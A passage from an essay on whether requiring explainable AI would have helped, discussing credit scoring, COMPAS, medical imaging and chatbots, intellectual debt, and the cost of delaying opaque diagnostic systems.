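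An accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people usually make the final decision using its advice. Buijsman cites an experiment in which recruiters did worse with an 85 per cent accurate model than with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. High average accuracy also doesn't help the person whose case went wrong. A loan applicant can correct a false figure once she knows what data the lender's model had. Buijsman argues that if the figures were right but the model drew a bad conclusion from them, the applicant needs to know its reasoning before she can dispute it.

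Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions, and suggests this is because they don't give people a real understanding of the model. If so, a strict explainability requirement would keep opaque AI out of high-risk uses, since nobody could meet it. He prefers to restrict AI to supporting roles in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. For example, a loan officer might use a language model to find the relevant documents and then decide from the documents.

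### Would a requirement have produced better explanations?

Requiring explanations could have made some systems more dangerous. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warned in 2021 that explanations of medical AI can give false reassurance, and they recommended thorough validation instead. When a heat map highlights the right part of an x-ray, doctors tend to assume the model found whatever they would have looked for there. If regulators had demanded explanations for imaging software from the start, developers might have supplied heat maps, and hospitals might have trusted the software more than it deserved.

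*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees, arguing that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. That may be true, but trials with doctors have so far found little or no clear benefit from adding an explanation to the system's advice. This makes a general requirement hard to defend, though a hospital could still use an explanation method that had been shown to help in a trial. Ghassemi's warning applies less to inherently interpretable models, where the calculation itself is the explanation, although people can overlook faults even in a formula they can see.

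People can also understand a decision and still find it unjust. In 2020 students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly according to their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They protested in cities around the country. Newman, writing for Brookings, uses this case to argue that explanations are not enough without independent audits and legal liability. But the case also shows why a readable rule is useful, because the students knew exactly what to object to, and the government withdrew the grades within days.

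It is less clear whether a requirement would have led developers to invent interpretable versions of today's most capable systems. Kästner and Crook give some reason to think more was possible. They argue that explainable AI research followed a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, matching each method to a particular user and task, and neglected how trained networks work as a whole. A refused applicant might get a counterfactual and an engineer a LIME explanation, but neither would learn how the network would behave in a new situation.

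The work Kästner and Crook recommend is slow. In their main example, researchers traced how an image classifier detects curves, through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They then built a version of the circuit with hand-set weights, and it responded in much the same way. With more money and people, researchers might have finished many more studies like this. But Kästner and Crook are writing about research strategy and do not claim that companies should have waited for the results. Mechanistic interpretability has since attracted far more effort, but researchers still cannot explain most of what a large language model does.

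A duty to explain decisions might even have worsened the neglect of interpretability research. A lender that has to send reasons to every refused applicant will pay for software that produces reasons for single decisions, but it doesn't need an account of the whole network. Only a requirement for interpretability would have given companies a direct reason to fund the research, and few governments have considered one.

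### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, coined the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they discover that something works but not why. People knew from 1897 that aspirin worked, for example, but didn't learn why until 1995. He modelled the term on technical debt, the extra work that programmers' quick fixes create later. Many banks still run their core systems in a programming language from the 1960s that few universities teach, and one of them paid consultants hundreds of millions of dollars to replace its core systems.

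Machine learning worries Zittrain more than drugs do because it brings this way of working to almost every field at once. If people don't know why a model works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Models will also feed on one another's outputs, and faults may arise between them that no single owner is responsible for. He illustrates this with two booksellers on Amazon, neither of which used machine learning. Each day one set its price for a book about flies at 99.83 per cent of the other's price, and the other set its own at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's. Every round therefore multiplied the prices by

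0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27

At that rate the prices doubled about every three rounds, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. The example illustrates the danger of interacting rules better than the danger of opaque ones. The sellers needed to monitor their prices, and a law requiring interpretable models would have made no difference because both rules were already simple enough to state in a sentence.

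Zittrain accepts that explanation can sometimes come later, since a life-saving drug is worth taking before anyone understands how it works. He wants institutions to record where they rely on answers they cannot explain. He also suggests that companies deposit copies of important algorithms and data with academics, who could then work on explaining the riskiest cases first.

The evidence that opacity becomes entrenched is mixed. Rudin reports that the discovery of equally accurate simple models did not slow the American justice system's move towards proprietary scores. She adds that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, so the shortage of interpretable models perpetuates itself. However, SCHUFA replaced its opaque score after the European court rulings. A company can apparently replace a single formula under enough legal pressure. Language models would be much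 harder to replace, because companies have built them into so many products and no interpretable model can do the same work.

### What waiting would have cost

The cost of delay depends on how much better the opaque system is than whatever people would use in the meantime:

cost of waiting = (extra correct decisions per case) × (cases per year) × (years of delay)

For COMPAS the first number is close to zero, because a short list of rules did about as well. For medical diagnosis it could be large. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians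 with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 such emergency cases a year. If it got the full benefit of 33 percentage points, each year of waiting would mean 3,300 fewer correct diagnoses. If its doctors followed the system in only a tenth of the cases where it would have helped them, the number would be 330. The real number might be even lower, because real patients are more complicated than simulated ones and a correct diagnosis doesn't always change the treatment.

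The study is strong evidence of what the system can do in a simulation. By London's standard, hospitals should still wait for trials with real patients before relying on it, and hardly anyone in this debate would object to that delay. But waiting for an interpretable system that diagnoses equally well could take decades, and such a system might never be built.

Waiting also prevents some harm. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time would get 2,000 of the 10,000 cases wrong, and a good explanation might help doctors catch some of those mistakes. Experiments so far suggest that it would not help them catch many. If a diagnostic system does well in clinical trials, there is only a weak case on these numbers for holding it back until someone can explain it.

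### Four uses under the three rules

The table below assumes that each rule was in force before the use began. Entries marked "Conjecture" depend on how developers or regulators would have responded. The others follow fairly directly from the rule and known facts about the systems.

| Use | Universal rule | Equal-performance rule | High-stakes rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Changed: lenders give reasons from the 1950s | Changed: many lenders keep to readable scorecards (conjecture) | Changed: lenders give reasons from the 1950s |
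| Parole and sentencing | Changed: defendants get reasons, perhaps without the weights (conjecture) | Blocked: COMPAS in its secret form, if someone compares it with a simple model (conjecture) | Changed: the company explains COMPAS or publishes it, or courts drop it |
| Medical imaging | Blocked, or permitted with heat maps (conjecture) | Mostly permitted (conjecture) | Blocked, or permitted with heat maps (conjecture) |
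| General-purpose chatbots | Blocked, if explanations have to be faithful | Permitted | Permitted, except for decisions such as loans and diagnoses |

In credit scoring, the universal and high-stakes rules would mainly have brought forward the duty to give reasons that Congress created in the 1970s. Early lenders used tables of points, so they could have read the reasons off the table. The equal-performance rule would have had more effect later, when lenders began adopting complex models. Rudin thinks her stronger mandate could "possibly" rule out proprietary credit scores. The results on FICO's data support her, but a newer opaque model might beat a scorecard by enough to stay legal.

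Robbins' approach would leave lenders a loophole. If only refusals need explaining, a lender could let an opaque model approve some applicants quickly and send everyone else to a readable scorecard. An applicant whom the scorecard refused would get an accurate explanation of that decision, but not of why the opaque model had failed to approve her.

The case for intervening is strongest in parole and sentencing, because COMPAS has shown no accuracy advantage that would justify its secrecy. But researchers published the comparison with short rule lists almost two decades after COMPAS appeared, so anyone who supports a ban from the start has to assume that someone would have made a similar comparison much sooner. Someone could have, because criminologists had used simple points systems for parole since the 1920s. The company might also have complied with a ban by publishing its weights, which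 on Rudin's reading would have made COMPAS interpretable. The AI Now Institute's minimum would have allowed the company to keep the weights from defendants if it opened the system to auditors. None of these outcomes would have made the predictions much more accurate or removed the racial disparity.

For medical imaging, the result depends on what regulators would have accepted as explanations. If heat maps had counted, the universal and high-stakes rules would have blocked very little and might have spread the false reassurance that Ghassemi describes. If developers had needed to prove that their explanations were faithful, hospitals would probably have gone without neural networks for years. The effect of the equal-performance rule would have depended on whether interpretable image networks match ordinary ones, as Rudin claims, and independent researchers would have to check that.

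A testing rule might have done more good in imaging than any of the three. Testing the software on x-rays from several other hospitals is a direct way to expose a network that relies on the word "portable". Rudin believes an interpretable model, or even an explanation of an opaque one, would also have exposed that fault.

The rules would have differed most in their effect on chatbots. OpenAI could not have released ChatGPT in 2022 if it had needed to explain the answers faithfully, and no company could meet that standard for a large language model today. MAI-DxO would probably not exist either, since it is built on such models. If the universal rule had required only an explanation, true or not, ChatGPT would have passed, because it can write plausible reasons for any answer. The equal-performance rule would have allowed ChatGPT under either standard, because no interpretable model performed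 nearly as well. A ban might have pushed companies to develop interpretable language models sooner, but that is pure conjecture, and OpenAI's experimental ones are still far more expensive to train and run than ordinary models.

The high-stakes rule would have let people use ChatGPT to draft an email but stopped a lender from using it to refuse a loan without a reliable explanation. The AI Now Institute made a similar suggestion in 2017, that developers of general-purpose models could license them for "approved uses" whose risks they had considered. A regulator could enforce such a licence against a bank or a hospital, but could do very little about someone who describes her chest pain to a chatbot and decides not to call an ambulance because of the answer.
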